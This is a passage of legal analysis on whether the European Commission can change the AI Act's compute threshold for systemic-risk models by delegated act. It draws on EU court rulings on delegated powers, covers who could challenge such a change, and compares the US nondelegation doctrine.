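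The General Court also allowed the Commission considerable political judgment. In discussing the precautionary principle, which allows the EU to act against a risk before the science is certain, it described deciding what level of risk is acceptable to society as a political choice, but it still gave the Commission broad discretion in managing risks. The legislature therefore does not have to make every arguably political choice itself, which helps the Commission when it decides how far below the largest training runs to set the threshold.

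There is also support for letting the Commission set numbers. Article 19 of the Taxonomy Regulation requires the Commission to make its screening criteria quantitative and to include thresholds as far as possible. These thresholds decide whether an activity counts as sustainable, and the General Court did not regard the criteria as essential. So a number that determines a legal category can apparently be a technical detail.

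Two differences limit the comparison with Article 51. The taxonomy contained no figure for nuclear power, so the Commission was filling a gap, whereas a new compute threshold would replace a number that the legislature chose. The legislature also gave the Commission more guidance in the Taxonomy Regulation. Article 19 of that regulation lists eleven requirements for the screening criteria, including conclusive scientific evidence and attention to short-term and long-term effects, while Article 51(3) of the AI Act has only the state-of-the-art clause.

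Classification as a systemic-risk model also has heavier consequences, because the AI Act imposes safety duties and fines, while the taxonomy mainly determines what investors may describe as green. A company challenging a lower compute threshold could therefore document the burden on its business much more easily than Austria could show that the taxonomy harmed financial firms.

The General Court also ruled on which reasons the Commission may rely on. The taxonomy accepts some "transitional" activities if no low-carbon alternative is technologically and economically feasible. The Commission considered that there were not enough available alternatives to nuclear power to meet demand reliably. Austria objected that this brought in security of supply, which was not an aim of the regulation. The court rejected this objection, holding that "feasible" concerned whether alternatives were practical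 and available, and that the Commission had to take security of supply into account anyway, because the treaties make it an aim of EU energy policy.

The Commission might use the same argument to bring the competitiveness of European companies, which the treaties also mention, into a decision on the compute threshold. This would be harder, because "state of the art" does not cover the cost of compliance the way "feasible" covers availability.

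The renewable-energy federation EREF (2025) complained that the judgment gave the Commission broad leeway to introduce politically sensitive measures by delegated act. According to Vindobona's *Austria Appeals Against Taxonomy Ruling in Dispute over “Green” Nuclear Power*, Austria has appealed to the Court of Justice, partly because it still thinks the Commission decided fundamental questions that belong to the legislature. The appeal appears to be pending.

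### Counting TikTok's users in the wrong kind of act

On the same day as the taxonomy judgment, the General Court annulled the supervisory fees that the Commission had charged TikTok and Meta for 2023. The DSA makes very large platforms pay for their own supervision, in proportion to their average monthly users in the EU. The Commission must set out the "detailed methodology" for the fees in a delegated act and can then set each company's fee in an implementing act.

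The Commission adopted a delegated act, but the act gave little detail on how to count users. It listed three sources: data reported by the platforms, information obtained on request, and "any other information available". The Commission then wrote a common counting method, which used figures from two data companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, and attached it to each fee decision. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the platforms' own figures and set out the method in a delegated act.

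In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union found a common method for counting users sensible, because the platforms counted them in different ways and the fees had to be comparable. But it held that the method was an "essential and indispensable" part of the fee, so the Commission had to put at least its main features in a delegated act. By attaching the method to individual decisions, the Commission had avoided consulting national experts and giving Parliament and the Council the chance to object. The General Court reached the same result in Meta's case, T-55/24, as eucrim's *Case T-055/24* summarises.

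The General Court called the counting method "essential" only because the Commission could not calculate the fee without it. The word has a different meaning in Article 290. If the method had been an essential element of the DSA in that sense, even a delegated act would have been unlawful, and the legislature would have had to write the method itself. The judgments therefore do not support the claim that counting training compute, or choosing a threshold for it, requires new legislation.

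The General Court's reasoning about the Commission's user-counting method raises a question about the Commission's guidelines on counting training compute. The Commission had described the method as a mere explanation of how it had processed the data. The Court looked at the method's wording, content and length, and found that it was a general document meant to apply to all providers. A provider could argue the same about the guidelines, especially if the Commission used a revision of them to move many models across the 10^25 threshold.

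The Commission has a good answer, at least for now. The DSA expressly required a delegated act for the fee method, while the AI Act does not require one for counting compute under Article 51(2). The guidelines also do not bind providers, whereas each platform had received a binding decision to pay a fee. A fine based only on the guidelines' counting rules would be easier to challenge, because a court would have to decide for itself what "computation used for its training" means.

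The General Court also rejected the Commission's argument that a detailed method in a delegated act would be "counter-productive" because it might need an update every year. It observed that the DSA's recitals foresee delegated acts precisely because markets and technology change. The same reasoning would apply if the Commission tried to avoid frequent delegated acts by changing the compute threshold, in effect, through guidelines. The Court held, against the Commission, that the number of users must have the same meaning throughout the DSA, whether it is used to designate a platform or to calculate its fee. By analogy, the Commission should count training compute in the same way for the 10^25 presumption and for the Annex XIII criteria on which it can designate a model.

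The General Court kept the fee decisions in effect for up to twelve months after the judgments became final, since it had found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay, so nobody got their money back immediately. A Commission spokesperson called the ruling "a purely formal correction" (Insurance Journal, 2025). That is accurate for the fees, but the correction gives Parliament and the Council a new opportunity to block the method.

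### Why one act survived and the others did not

The table compares the five acts with a new compute threshold.

| Act | What the legislature had settled | Whether the Commission's power covered the change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner test | Labels must reflect consumption during use | It covered the test, but not a test that ignored use | Annulled in 2018 |
| Nitrogen-oxide limits | 80 mg/km, including in real driving | No, only tests, procedures and requirements | Annulled in 2018; annulment set aside in 2022 because the cities could not sue |
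| Pesticide criteria | A ban in principle on harmful endocrine disruptors | It covered the criteria; Parliament denied that it covered exemptions | Parliament objected in 2017 and the Commission dropped the exemption |
| Nuclear power in the taxonomy | General conditions, and the exclusion of solid fossil fuels | Yes | Upheld in 2025, under appeal |
| Method of counting users | Fees in proportion to users | Yes, but only by delegated act | Annulled in 2025, with effects maintained |
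| New compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP, which the Commission may amend | Yes | No case yet |

In the vacuum cleaner and car cases, the Commission's act worked against a decision the legislature had already made, whereas in the taxonomy case the legislature had left the point open. Economic stakes do not explain the pattern, since the rules on nuclear power matter far more to the economy than the energy label on a vacuum cleaner.

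Practical difficulties didn't excuse the Commission either. The courts rejected its arguments that loaded receptacles gave unreliable results, that road tests were imprecise and that a counting method would need constant updates, although all three were reasonable. A practical argument succeeded in the taxonomy case, but as a reason for the legislature to leave technical choices to the Commission, not as a reason for the Commission to depart from a choice the legislature had made. The difficulty of measuring AI capabilities could therefore help to defend the delegation in Article 51(3), but it would not justify a threshold that no longer identified the most advanced models.

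Whether an act loosens or tightens the rules seems to matter less. The emission limits and the pesticide exemption both reduced protection, and both ran into legal objections. But Austria also argued that the nuclear criteria protected the environment too little, and it lost. This helps a Commission that wants to raise the compute threshold, as long as it can show that the higher threshold still fits the legislature's definition of high-impact capabilities.

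The compute threshold has something in common with both the car case and the taxonomy case. The legislature set the number, as it did for nitrogen oxides, but in the next paragraph of the same article it told the Commission to change that number when necessary. None of the acts that failed rested on such a provision, so a moderate update is closer to the taxonomy case. That comparison would be weaker if the Court of Justice accepted Austria's argument that admitting nuclear power to the category was a fundamental choice. Opponents of a new threshold could then argue that deciding which AI models start out in the systemic-risk class is also a fundamental choice.

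## Who could challenge a change, and what a court would review

Anyone challenging a new threshold in court needs standing as well as a good legal argument. Paris, Brussels and Madrid lacked standing in the case about car emission limits. Whether a challenger has standing depends largely on which measure they attack and how it affects their own legal position.

### Attacking the power or a use of it

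A claimant could challenge Article 51(3), which empowers the Commission to change the thresholds, or wait for a delegated act and challenge that. In the first case, the court would review Article 51(3) against the treaties, and Parliament and the Council would be the defendants. In the second, it would review the new threshold against both the AI Act and the treaties, and the Commission would be the defendant.

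If a court struck down the compute part of Article 51(3), the threshold would stay at 10^25 until the legislature changed it. That would suit a provider who fears a lower threshold, but not the French government or the German industry groups, who want a higher one. If the court annulled only a delegated act, the Commission could try again with a different threshold or better reasons.

Companies can rarely challenge the legislation itself. Chamon lists the main judgments on delegation since the Lisbon Treaty, which created delegated acts in 2009. All but one concerned legislation, and all arose from disputes between EU institutions or actions by member states.

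### Direct actions and the two-month limit

Under Article 263 TFEU, member states, Parliament, the Council and the Commission can ask the EU courts to annul an act without showing that it affects them. A company or individual can challenge a decision addressed to it, or an act of "direct and individual concern" to it. Since 1963 the Court of Justice has read "individual" so strictly that hardly anyone meets the condition when challenging a law of general application.

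The Lisbon Treaty made it easier for companies to challenge "regulatory acts" that concern them directly and need no implementing measures. Chamon notes that Dyson could sue over the vacuum cleaner test only because of this change. In the leading judgment on the term, *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami and Others v European Parliament and Council* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that regulatory acts don't include legislative acts, so a provider can't use this easier route against the AI Act itself. It can use the route against a delegated act that sets a new threshold, because a delegated act is non-legislative even when it amends a law.

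Claimants have two months to sue. Under the courts' rules, that period begins fourteen days after publication for a published act and is extended by ten days for distance. Repasi, in *The Legal Standing of a Member of the European Parliament*, gives 10 October 2022 as the last day for challenging the taxonomy's nuclear and gas criteria, which the Official Journal had published on 15 July. The AI Act was published on 12 July 2024, so by the same calculation the time for a direct action against Article 51(3) ended on 7 October 2024.

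The time limit for suing runs from publication, even if the act applies only later. If the Commission published a lower threshold in March that took effect the following January, a provider would have to sue by about early June. The court could not reject the case as premature. In a judgment summarised on Lexploria, an EU court reasoned that institutions could otherwise prevent individuals from suing by postponing the date on which an act applies.

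### Whether the Omnibus restarted the clock

The Omnibus of July 2026 might have given member states a second chance to challenge Article 51(3). In a 2007 judgment on social security benefits, *Commission v Parliament and Council*, the Court of Justice held that amending a provision creates a new right of action against that provision and against unamended provisions that form a whole with it. An act that merely confirms an earlier one does not have this effect.

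The European Parliament and Council replaced the paragraph under which the power in Article 51(3) "shall be conferred on the Commission" for five years. A member state could argue that the two provisions form a whole, because Article 51(3) describes the power and the paragraph grants it for a fixed term, and that the legislature has just adopted the paragraph again.

However, the Omnibus changed neither the compute threshold nor the start of the five-year term. If copying an old entry into a longer list were enough to reopen the time limit for a challenge, every addition to the list would reopen it for all the powers already there. This objection seems stronger, but the question is open. The period for suing over the Omnibus ends on 19 October 2026, so a member state relying on the 2007 judgment would have to sue by then.

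A member state that missed both deadlines could still contest Article 51(3). Under Article 277 TFEU, any party to a case about another measure can plead that the general act it is based on is invalid, even after the time limit for challenging that act has passed. The Court of Justice has accepted that "any party" includes member states. A government could therefore wait for a new threshold, challenge it within two months and plead that Article 51(3) was invalid from the start.

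### Contesting a later decision

Providers can use the same plea of illegality. Suppose the Commission lowers the threshold to 3 × 10^24 and a provider with a model at 5 × 10^24 argues that its model presents no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, its decision is addressed to the provider, so the provider clearly has standing to challenge it and can plead in that action that the lower threshold is unlawful. If the court agrees, it will disapply the threshold in that case and annul the rejection, but the delegated act will formally remain in place for everyone else.

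DK Recycling took this route in the emissions case, though its plea against the Commission's general allocation rules failed on its merits.

A provider could also wait until it is fined and challenge the threshold then. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase a fine, which goes further than annulment. But waiting is risky because, since *TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf*, a 1994 judgment on state aid, EU courts have refused to let a party question an act later if it could undoubtedly have challenged it directly and let the deadline pass. It is less clear how far this applies to general rules, but a provider with a model between the old threshold and a new, lower one would still be wise to sue at once.

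A plea of illegality is of little use against the present threshold. A provider fined over a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might argue that the Commission should have updated the threshold long ago, but the legislature itself chose 10^25, and the Commission's delay does not make that figure unlawful.

### Through a national court

A national court that thinks an EU act is invalid must refer the question to the Court of Justice, because it may not set the act aside itself. Many challenges to EU rules begin with a decision by a national authority, but there will be hardly any such decisions on the compute threshold, since the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models, as the recitals of the Omnibus confirm.

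The remaining route is a dispute between private parties. A provision of the AI Act adds the Act to the laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions in national courts, and the Omnibus made that provision apply from July 2026. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, a consumer organisation could sue the provider of a model at 6 × 10^25 for failing to assess its risks. The provider would answer that its model is no longer in the class. The organisation could reply that the increase is invalid, and the national court could ask the Court of Justice to decide.

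This is probably the only way for a campaign group to get a higher threshold reviewed without a government's help. It would take years, and the group would need a case about harm to consumers in which the classification made a difference.

### Standing against a lower or a higher threshold

A lower threshold would give a newly covered provider a good claim to standing. Once the delegated act applied, the provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the duties of Article 55, without any authority first making a decision. The provider could contest its classification, but it would have to notify whatever the Commission replied, and nothing in Article 52 suspends the other duties in the meantime. Both points count against an objection the Commission might raise, that only its reply to the provider's arguments settles the provider's position.

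The titanium dioxide cases support the provider. Manufacturers, importers, users and suppliers of the white pigment won an action against a delegated regulation that amended a law to put certain powders in a stricter category. A developer that has only thought about training a model above the new threshold is in a weaker position, because its legal situation has not changed.

Few parties could challenge a higher threshold. Providers whose models drop out of the systemic-risk class have no reason to sue. A provider that stays in the class may resent paying for safety tests when a competitor no longer has to, but its own duties are unchanged. Economic disadvantage does not establish direct concern, which requires a change in the claimant's legal position. A campaign group worried about public safety fails the same condition, even if its worry is well founded.

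Opponents of the nuclear criteria tried other ways around this obstacle. According to Repasi, environmental organisations asked the Commission for an internal review under the EU's rules on access to justice in environmental matters. Such a review can lead to a court case, but the rules cover environmental law, so they would not help with the AI Act. Repasi, a member of the European Parliament, sued in his own name, and the General Court dismissed his action as inadmissible in 2023. Campaign groups also cannot join a member state's action against the Commission, because the Court's statute bars private parties from intervening in such cases.

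A higher threshold would therefore reach court only if a government, Parliament or the Council was concerned enough to sue. Governments sometimes sue without much support. When Austria challenged the nuclear criteria, ten countries backed the Commission, NucNet reports. But France and Germany have asked for a higher compute threshold, so a challenge would have to come from another government or from Parliament. Parliament has sued over a delegated act before, in the case about transport funding, and it can sue even if it did not object to the act earlier.

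### What judges check closely

EU courts check for themselves whether the Commission had the power to adopt an act. They also check whether it followed the procedure, for example by consulting the member states' experts, and whether it gave reasons. They review political and economic choices and complex technical assessments more leniently, looking mainly for manifest errors. *Dyson* established that this leniency does not extend to whether the Commission stayed within its power.

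A new compute threshold would raise both kinds of question. Judges would decide for themselves whether "state of the art" refers to the most advanced models or to a fixed level of capability, because that is a question of interpretation. If they decided it refers to the most advanced models, estimating those models' training compute would be a technical assessment, and setting the threshold at a tenth of that figure rather than a fifth would involve discretion. To succeed on either point, a claimant would have to show that the Commission was plainly wrong.

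The claimant will therefore say that the Commission went beyond its power, and the Commission will say that the claimant merely disagrees with its estimates. The claimant's description would suit a challenge to a threshold set at 10^24 to keep covering models with the capabilities of 2023, but not a dispute over whether 8 × 10^25 would be better than 10^26.

### Titanium dioxide and the missing factor

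A court can annul an act even when its review is lenient. In 2016 the French food and health safety agency proposed classifying titanium dioxide, a pigment used in paints, medicines, food and toys, as a carcinogen by inhalation. The following year the risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) agreed that some classification was justified. In 2019 the Commission classified titanium dioxide powders containing at least 1% very small particles as suspected carcinogens. It did so in a delegated regulation that amended the law on classifying chemicals to adapt it to "technical and scientific progress".

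The classification relied heavily on one study, in which rats that breathed in the pigment developed lung tumours. The companies argued that the result was unreliable because the rats had inhaled so much dust that their lungs could no longer clear it. The committee had calculated how full the lungs were using the standard density of titanium dioxide particles. But tiny particles clump together with gaps between them, so a given weight takes up more room than that density implies. The committee had not considered this, and may have underestimated the overload.

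The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. France and the Commission appealed, and Advocate General Ćapeta recommended overturning the annulment, according to Mondaq's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of TiO₂ classification*. In *France v CWS Powder Coatings and Others* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the annulment. It held that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself that the density value was inappropriate, which was a scientific question, but had been entitled to find that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors in assessing the study.

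The two findings are hard to separate, because a judge who calls clumping a relevant factor has already formed a view of the science. The distinction is still useful to the Commission. A court will probably not replace the Commission's estimate of the largest training runs with its own, but it may annul a threshold if the Commission ignored something that obviously matters to the estimate.

For compute, the AI Act names some of those factors. Article 51(3) mentions algorithmic improvements, so the Commission could hardly justify a tenfold increase by citing the growth of the largest training runs without considering better training methods. Recital 111 adds synthetic data generation. If the Commission relied on estimates that covered only the main training run, it would measure too little, much as the committee did with the rats' lungs. It could answer both objections by discussing these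 factors and explaining why it gave them little weight.

The Commission's error in the titanium dioxide case was also in the committee opinion it had followed. Hiring outside experts would therefore not protect the Commission if it based a threshold on a study with an important gap.

The taxonomy case had a better-documented record. According to Linklaters' *EU General Court upholds Commission's classification of nuclear energy*, preparing the act involved a technical expert group, the member states' experts, an impact assessment and several rounds of public comment. The General Court found that Austria had failed to show a manifest error. The Commission is not obliged to produce as large a record for a new compute threshold, but a thin one would make the change easier to challenge.

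### What happens after annulment

An annulled act normally counts as never having existed, and the institution that adopted it must take the steps needed to comply with the judgment. If a court annulled a delegated act that replaced 10^25 with 10^26, the threshold would return to 10^25. If the act had also supplemented the benchmarks, the court could leave that part in place if it made sense on its own. In the titanium dioxide case, the General Court annulled the delegated regulation only "in so far as it concerns" that substance.

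Annulling an increase in the threshold with full retroactive effect would be hard on providers that had relied on a published regulation. Those with models between 10^25 and 10^26 would have been in the systemic-risk class all along, without having tested their models or reported incidents. Article 264 TFEU allows a court to keep some or all of an annulled act's effects in place, and a court would probably do so here, at least for the past.

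Defendants often ask the court to maintain the effects of an act it annuls. In the dispute over supervisory fees, the Commission made this request to the General Court of the European Union, which agreed for a limited time. Judges would have less reason to agree if a threshold were unlawfully low, because annulling it would relieve providers of duties without imposing new ones.

Even without such an order, an annulled threshold could stay in force for a long time. An appeal does not normally suspend a judgment of the General Court, but under the Court's statute, a judgment that annuls a regulation takes effect only when the time for an appeal has passed or the appeal has failed. The titanium dioxide classification and its labelling duties therefore ended only in August 2025 (eco-INSTITUT, 2025), two years and eight months after the General Court annulled the classification. Over a period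 of that length, the largest training runs would become roughly 40 to 75 times bigger at the growth rates in the study by Erben and colleagues.

The Commission might well replace a contested compute threshold before the court ruled on it. A provider would then have to show that it would still benefit from annulment, for instance because it faced a fine for the period when the threshold applied. A claimant can ask the court to suspend the act while the case is pending, but must show urgency and a risk of serious and irreparable harm. Courts rarely accept compliance costs as irreparable harm.

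### The earlier veto

Parliament and the Council have at most six months to object to a delegated act, so their review would end long before any court ruled on it. If either objects, the act never enters into force, so a court would have nothing to annul.

For a campaign group without standing, persuading members of Parliament is therefore more realistic than litigation, though the majority needed to block a change is hard to reach. In July 2022, an objection to the nuclear and gas criteria needed 353 votes in Parliament and received 278, with 328 against. Austria went to court only after that vote failed.

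A veto would keep the threshold at 10^25, but opponents of a higher threshold who think 10^25 is already too high would still need the Commission to propose a lower one.

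## How US nondelegation law would treat a similar power

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress but has no clause like Article 290 TFEU on delegating part of it to the executive. The courts have filled the gap with the nondelegation doctrine, the rule that Congress may not give its legislative power away. Whittingham's *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* traces the rule to the Constitution's structure rather than its text. Federal courts would almost certainly uphold an act of Congress worded like Article 51(3). Yet US legislatures that have put compute thresholds into law have mostly kept the power to change them.

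### The intelligible-principle test

The test for a valid delegation comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). The Supreme Court upheld a statute that set import duties and let the President raise or lower them by up to 50% to equalise production costs at home and abroad, because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts now mostly ask whether a statute makes clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) notes that the Court has applied the test flexibly, for example by upholding a power to set "fair and equitable" prices.

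The Supreme Court has struck down a delegation for lack of guidance only twice, both times in 1935. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress had let the President ban the shipment of certain petroleum products without saying when or why he should do so. In *Schechter Poultry*, it had let him approve "codes of fair competition" for any trade, with little guidance beyond the general aim of reviving the economy. The Court overturned the convictions of Brooklyn poultry dealers for violating one of these codes.

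*Touby v. United States* (1991) is closer to the compute threshold because it concerned an official's power to add things to a legal category with fixed consequences. Chemists were slightly altering illegal drugs to make new, legal ones, and the normal procedure for banning a substance was too slow to keep up. Congress therefore let the Attorney General place a drug in the strictest category for a year, with a possible six-month extension, when this was necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, convicted over a stimulant called Euphoria, argued that a power to create crimes requires more guidance from Congress than other powers.

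In Touby v. United States (1991), the Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress must give more specific guidance when it delegates power to make rules that carry criminal penalties, because it found the guidance sufficient either way. Before temporarily banning a drug, the Attorney General had to consider how people were abusing it, how widespread the abuse was and what risk it posed to public health, and had to give 30 days' notice. The Court also held that defendants could contest the temporary ban at their trial, much as a provider could use a plea of illegality to challenge a new compute threshold.

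*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) concerned numerical limits on air pollution. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In 1997 the agency tightened its limits for ozone and fine particles. A lower court objected that the agency had no criterion for deciding how much ozone to allow, since ozone may do some harm at any concentration above zero.

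The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that objection. It had never required Congress to supply such a criterion, and "requisite" was enough because it meant neither more nor less strict than necessary. The Court added that Congress must give more guidance when it confers more power. An agency may need hardly any to define a "country elevator", a type of grain store, but needs substantial guidance to set air standards that affect the whole economy. The lower court had also invited the EPA to repair the statute by reading its own power more narrowly, but the Supreme Court said that an agency cannot do this. Under that rule, the Commission could not make up for an imprecise Article 51(3) by reading it narrowly.

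By 2019 several justices wanted a stricter rule. *Gundy v. United States* concerned a 2006 law that required sex offenders to register. Congress had authorized the Attorney General to "specify the applicability" of the law to the roughly half a million people convicted before it passed. Herman Gundy, one of them, argued that this let a prosecutor decide whom a criminal law covered.

The Supreme Court rejected Gundy's challenge by five votes to three. Justice Kagan and three colleagues read the statute as requiring the Attorney General to register all earlier offenders as soon as feasible, which left him to decide only the timing. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the Court's approach if a majority were willing. Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas. He thought Congress had to make the policy decisions itself, but the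 executive could fill in details or find the facts on which a rule depended. Justice Kavanaugh did not take part, so a majority for a stricter doctrine seemed possible.

### *FCC v. Consumers' Research*

The next major case, in June 2025, concerned the charges that US telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate every quarter by dividing the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue. For the first quarter of 2022, the rate was 25.2% of relevant revenue. Companies may pass the cost on to their customers.

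Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, sued with a company and several consumers. It objected that Congress had set neither a rate nor a maximum, and that the FCC relied on projections from the private company that administers the fund. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the combination unconstitutional without deciding whether either feature would be unlawful on its own.

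The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Kagan wrote for the majority, which included Roberts and Kavanaugh. She rejected the claim that a law raising revenue must set a numeric limit, because the Court had refused to create a special rule for taxes in 1928 and 1989, and because such a rule would endanger other laws, including the one that lets the Federal Reserve Board charge its regional banks enough to cover its expenses.

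Kagan also thought that a numerical cap was a poor measure of an agency's discretion. If Congress let the FCC collect any sum up to $5 trillion, the cap would not restrain the agency. Strict standards could restrain an agency tightly without a cap.

Kagan then considered the requirement that the FCC collect an amount "sufficient" for its programmes, which she read as setting both a maximum and a minimum. Someone asked to order sufficient food for five people would not be following the instruction if they ordered 500 pizzas. But a sufficient amount is only a limit if the programme itself has limits. Kagan found those limits in the rest of the law, which identified who could receive subsidies and required the services to be essential, affordable and already in use by most residential customers.

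The law also described universal service as an "evolving level" of service that the FCC had to redefine periodically as technology advanced. The challengers argued that this let the FCC redefine the programme at will. Kagan answered that a fixed definition, such as a landline in every home, would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC could add new services, but only if they met the same criteria as the old ones.

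The private company's role was permissible because the FCC reviewed its projections and made the final decision. The majority also held that two lawful arrangements do not become unlawful when combined.

Kavanaugh agreed with all of this, but broad delegations worried him less than they once had because courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Judges now decide for themselves what limits a statute places on an agency. He thought the nondelegation doctrine should play an even smaller role in foreign policy and national security, because the President has constitutional powers of his own there. He was still concerned about independent agencies, whose heads the President could not dismiss at will. Voters who dislike such an agency's rules have no elected official to blame. He suggested either giving the President control of these agencies or applying a stricter test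 to them, perhaps by requiring Congress to approve their rules.

Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He accepted the intelligible-principle test for the purposes of the case, but argued that the test is stricter when Congress delegates a greater power, and that taxation is among the greatest. He found no case in which the Court had let an agency set a domestic tax without a rate from Congress. In a few older laws on property taxes, Congress had capped the total instead, but the FCC's law had neither a rate nor a cap.

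Gorsuch argued that the supposed limits had not worked in practice. The rate had risen from less than 4% in 1998 to almost 37% in 2025, and annual spending had nearly doubled after inflation. Kagan replied that 1998 was the wrong starting point because some programmes had barely begun, and that the cost had been roughly constant since 1999. Gorsuch also accused the majority of rewriting the law by turning factors that the FCC had to "consider" into conditions that every service must meet.

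The majority left open whether two other provisions contained enough guidance, which gave Gorsuch some comfort. Those provisions let the FCC fund "additional" and "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health care providers.

### Rulings and petitions since June 2025

The Court has not revived the doctrine since then. In February 2026 it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a 1977 law on economic emergencies did not authorise the President to impose tariffs, so it did not need to rule on whether Congress could have given him such an open-ended power. The Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) had predicted that challenges to the tariffs might win five votes more easily as questions of statutory interpretation.

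In June 2026 the Court ruled on the independent agencies that had troubled Kavanaugh. *Trump v. Slaughter* ended the protection against dismissal by the President that Congress had given members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The next day, Reason's *Here are some ways SCOTUS can constrain federal agencies* (2026) suggested ways to limit agencies that Trump now controls. Because the President can now control these agencies, Kavanaugh has less reason to want a stricter nondelegation test for them. But Roberts and Gorsuch commented in the case on how much the FTC can decide under a law against "unfair or deceptive" practices. Mondaq's *Justices Roberts And Gorsuch Cast Doubt On The FTC’s UDAP Rulemaking Authority* describes their comments as a possible sign of future challenges.

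*Choice Refrigerants v. EPA* would have been a better test of numerical powers. In 2020 Congress ordered an 85% reduction in hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration, and left the EPA to divide the remaining production allowances among companies. One of those companies argued that Congress had supplied no principle for the division. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many cases against federal agencies, upheld the law. The company's lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance say the court did so by borrowing allocation rules from the Clean Air Act (*NCLA Presses Supreme Court to Hear Choice Refrigerants v. EPA Case*, 2026). Three weeks later, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority* (Clark, 2026) reported that the justices had declined a case about the limits on Congress's power, which appears to be this one. Declining to hear a case leaves the lower court's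 judgment in place without endorsing it.

Lower courts have not tightened the test for criminal rules either. The Cato Institute's *Congress Can’t Delegate Away Its Power to Define Crimes* describes the prosecution of Gregory Pheasant for riding a dirt bike without a taillight on federal land in Nevada, which broke a rule that officials had written under a 1976 statute. A trial judge dismissed the charge on nondelegation grounds, but the Ninth Circuit reinstated it and refused to apply a stricter standard to crimes.

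The more active dispute is over delegation to private bodies. Congress let a private horse-racing authority propose and enforce safety and doping rules under FTC supervision. The Fifth Circuit held the enforcement part invalid because the authority could investigate, fine and sue without the FTC's prior approval. The Sixth Circuit upheld the scheme because the FTC could review penalties and tighten its supervision. According to the Congressional Research Service, petitions in both cases were pending before the Supreme Court in September 2026.

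### A US version of Article 51(3)

Suppose Congress passed a law with the AI Act's definitions, duties and compute presumption, and gave the Secretary of Commerce the Commission's task of keeping the 10^25 figure in line with the state of the art.

The law would pass the majority's test fairly easily. Its general policy would be to put the most advanced models under stricter rules, and its definition of high-impact capabilities would give meaning to "state of the art", much as the rest of the telecommunications law did for "universal service". It would set a boundary by letting the Secretary change the threshold only to keep up with technology. The Secretary would have one criterion where the FCC had several, but the EPA also has only one, very general criterion, and the limits it sets affect far more of the economy than a rule for a few dozen AI developers would.

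The best precedent for such a law is Justice Kagan's treatment of the "evolving level" of universal service in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In both cases the legislature knew that technology would overtake a fixed description, so it asked an agency to update the description for a purpose that stays the same. The lack of a maximum or minimum threshold would not be a constitutional problem, since the Court did not require a cap even where an agency was collecting billions of dollars.

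The majority's method would still leave the Secretary with less freedom than the wording suggests. A court would decide for itself what the threshold should follow. If it chose the largest training runs, as an EU court probably would, it could overturn a threshold meant to cover a fixed level of capability. The Secretary would still decide how far below the largest runs to set the threshold, which is the kind of policy judgment that *Whitman* leaves to agencies. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear wording before they accept that Congress gave an agency a power of vast economic and political significance. The doctrine would probably not stop a moderate update, because Congress would have expressly told the Secretary to change the threshold.

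The three dissenters' votes are harder to predict. Gorsuch's demand for a rate or a cap in the FCC case was about taxes, and a compute threshold raises no money. But he also wrote that Congress must give far more detailed instructions when an agency is to regulate an entire industry. In *Gundy* he wanted Congress to make the policy decisions and leave the executive to find facts and fill in details. The imagined law would not expressly decide what the threshold should follow, and that would probably be enough for him to vote against it.

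He would also notice that the power lacks limits. In his account of *J. W. Hampton*, the tariff law was valid because Congress had set the rate, let the President change it by no more than 50% and required specific findings about costs before any change. A similar limit on the compute threshold would allow only values between 5 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Secretary could not raise it to 10^26. Congress could satisfy him with a more useful rule by setting the threshold by formula, for example at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, rounded to a power of ten. The Secretary would then only have to establish how much compute that run used.

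A critic could adapt the argument about the growth of the FCC's fund, pointing out that the Secretary had raised the threshold tenfold without any change in the law. The Secretary would answer that the largest training runs had grown faster than that, so the threshold had fallen relative to them, just as Kagan adjusted the fund's spending for inflation. That answer works only if the threshold is meant to keep pace with the largest runs.

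Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the text of the AI Act, and that part would need redrafting for the United States, where an official cannot amend a statute. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the President cancel individual spending and tax provisions after signing them, because only Congress, with the President's signature or over his veto, can change enacted law. The Court distinguished old tariff laws under which the President had to suspend an exemption if he found that certain conditions had arisen. Congress could avoid the problem by defining the threshold as 10^25 FLOP "or such other figure as the Secretary sets by regulation". The statute would then authorize the Secretary's figure to apply without any change to the statute's text.

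The Secretary could rely on outside estimates of training compute, which are often the only ones available, as long as the Secretary makes the final decision. Under *Consumers' Research*, an agency may use private recommendations if they cannot take effect without its approval, even if it nearly always approves them. A law that adopted whatever number a group of developers published would be much harder to defend, because in 1936 the Court struck down a similar scheme that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their smaller competitors.

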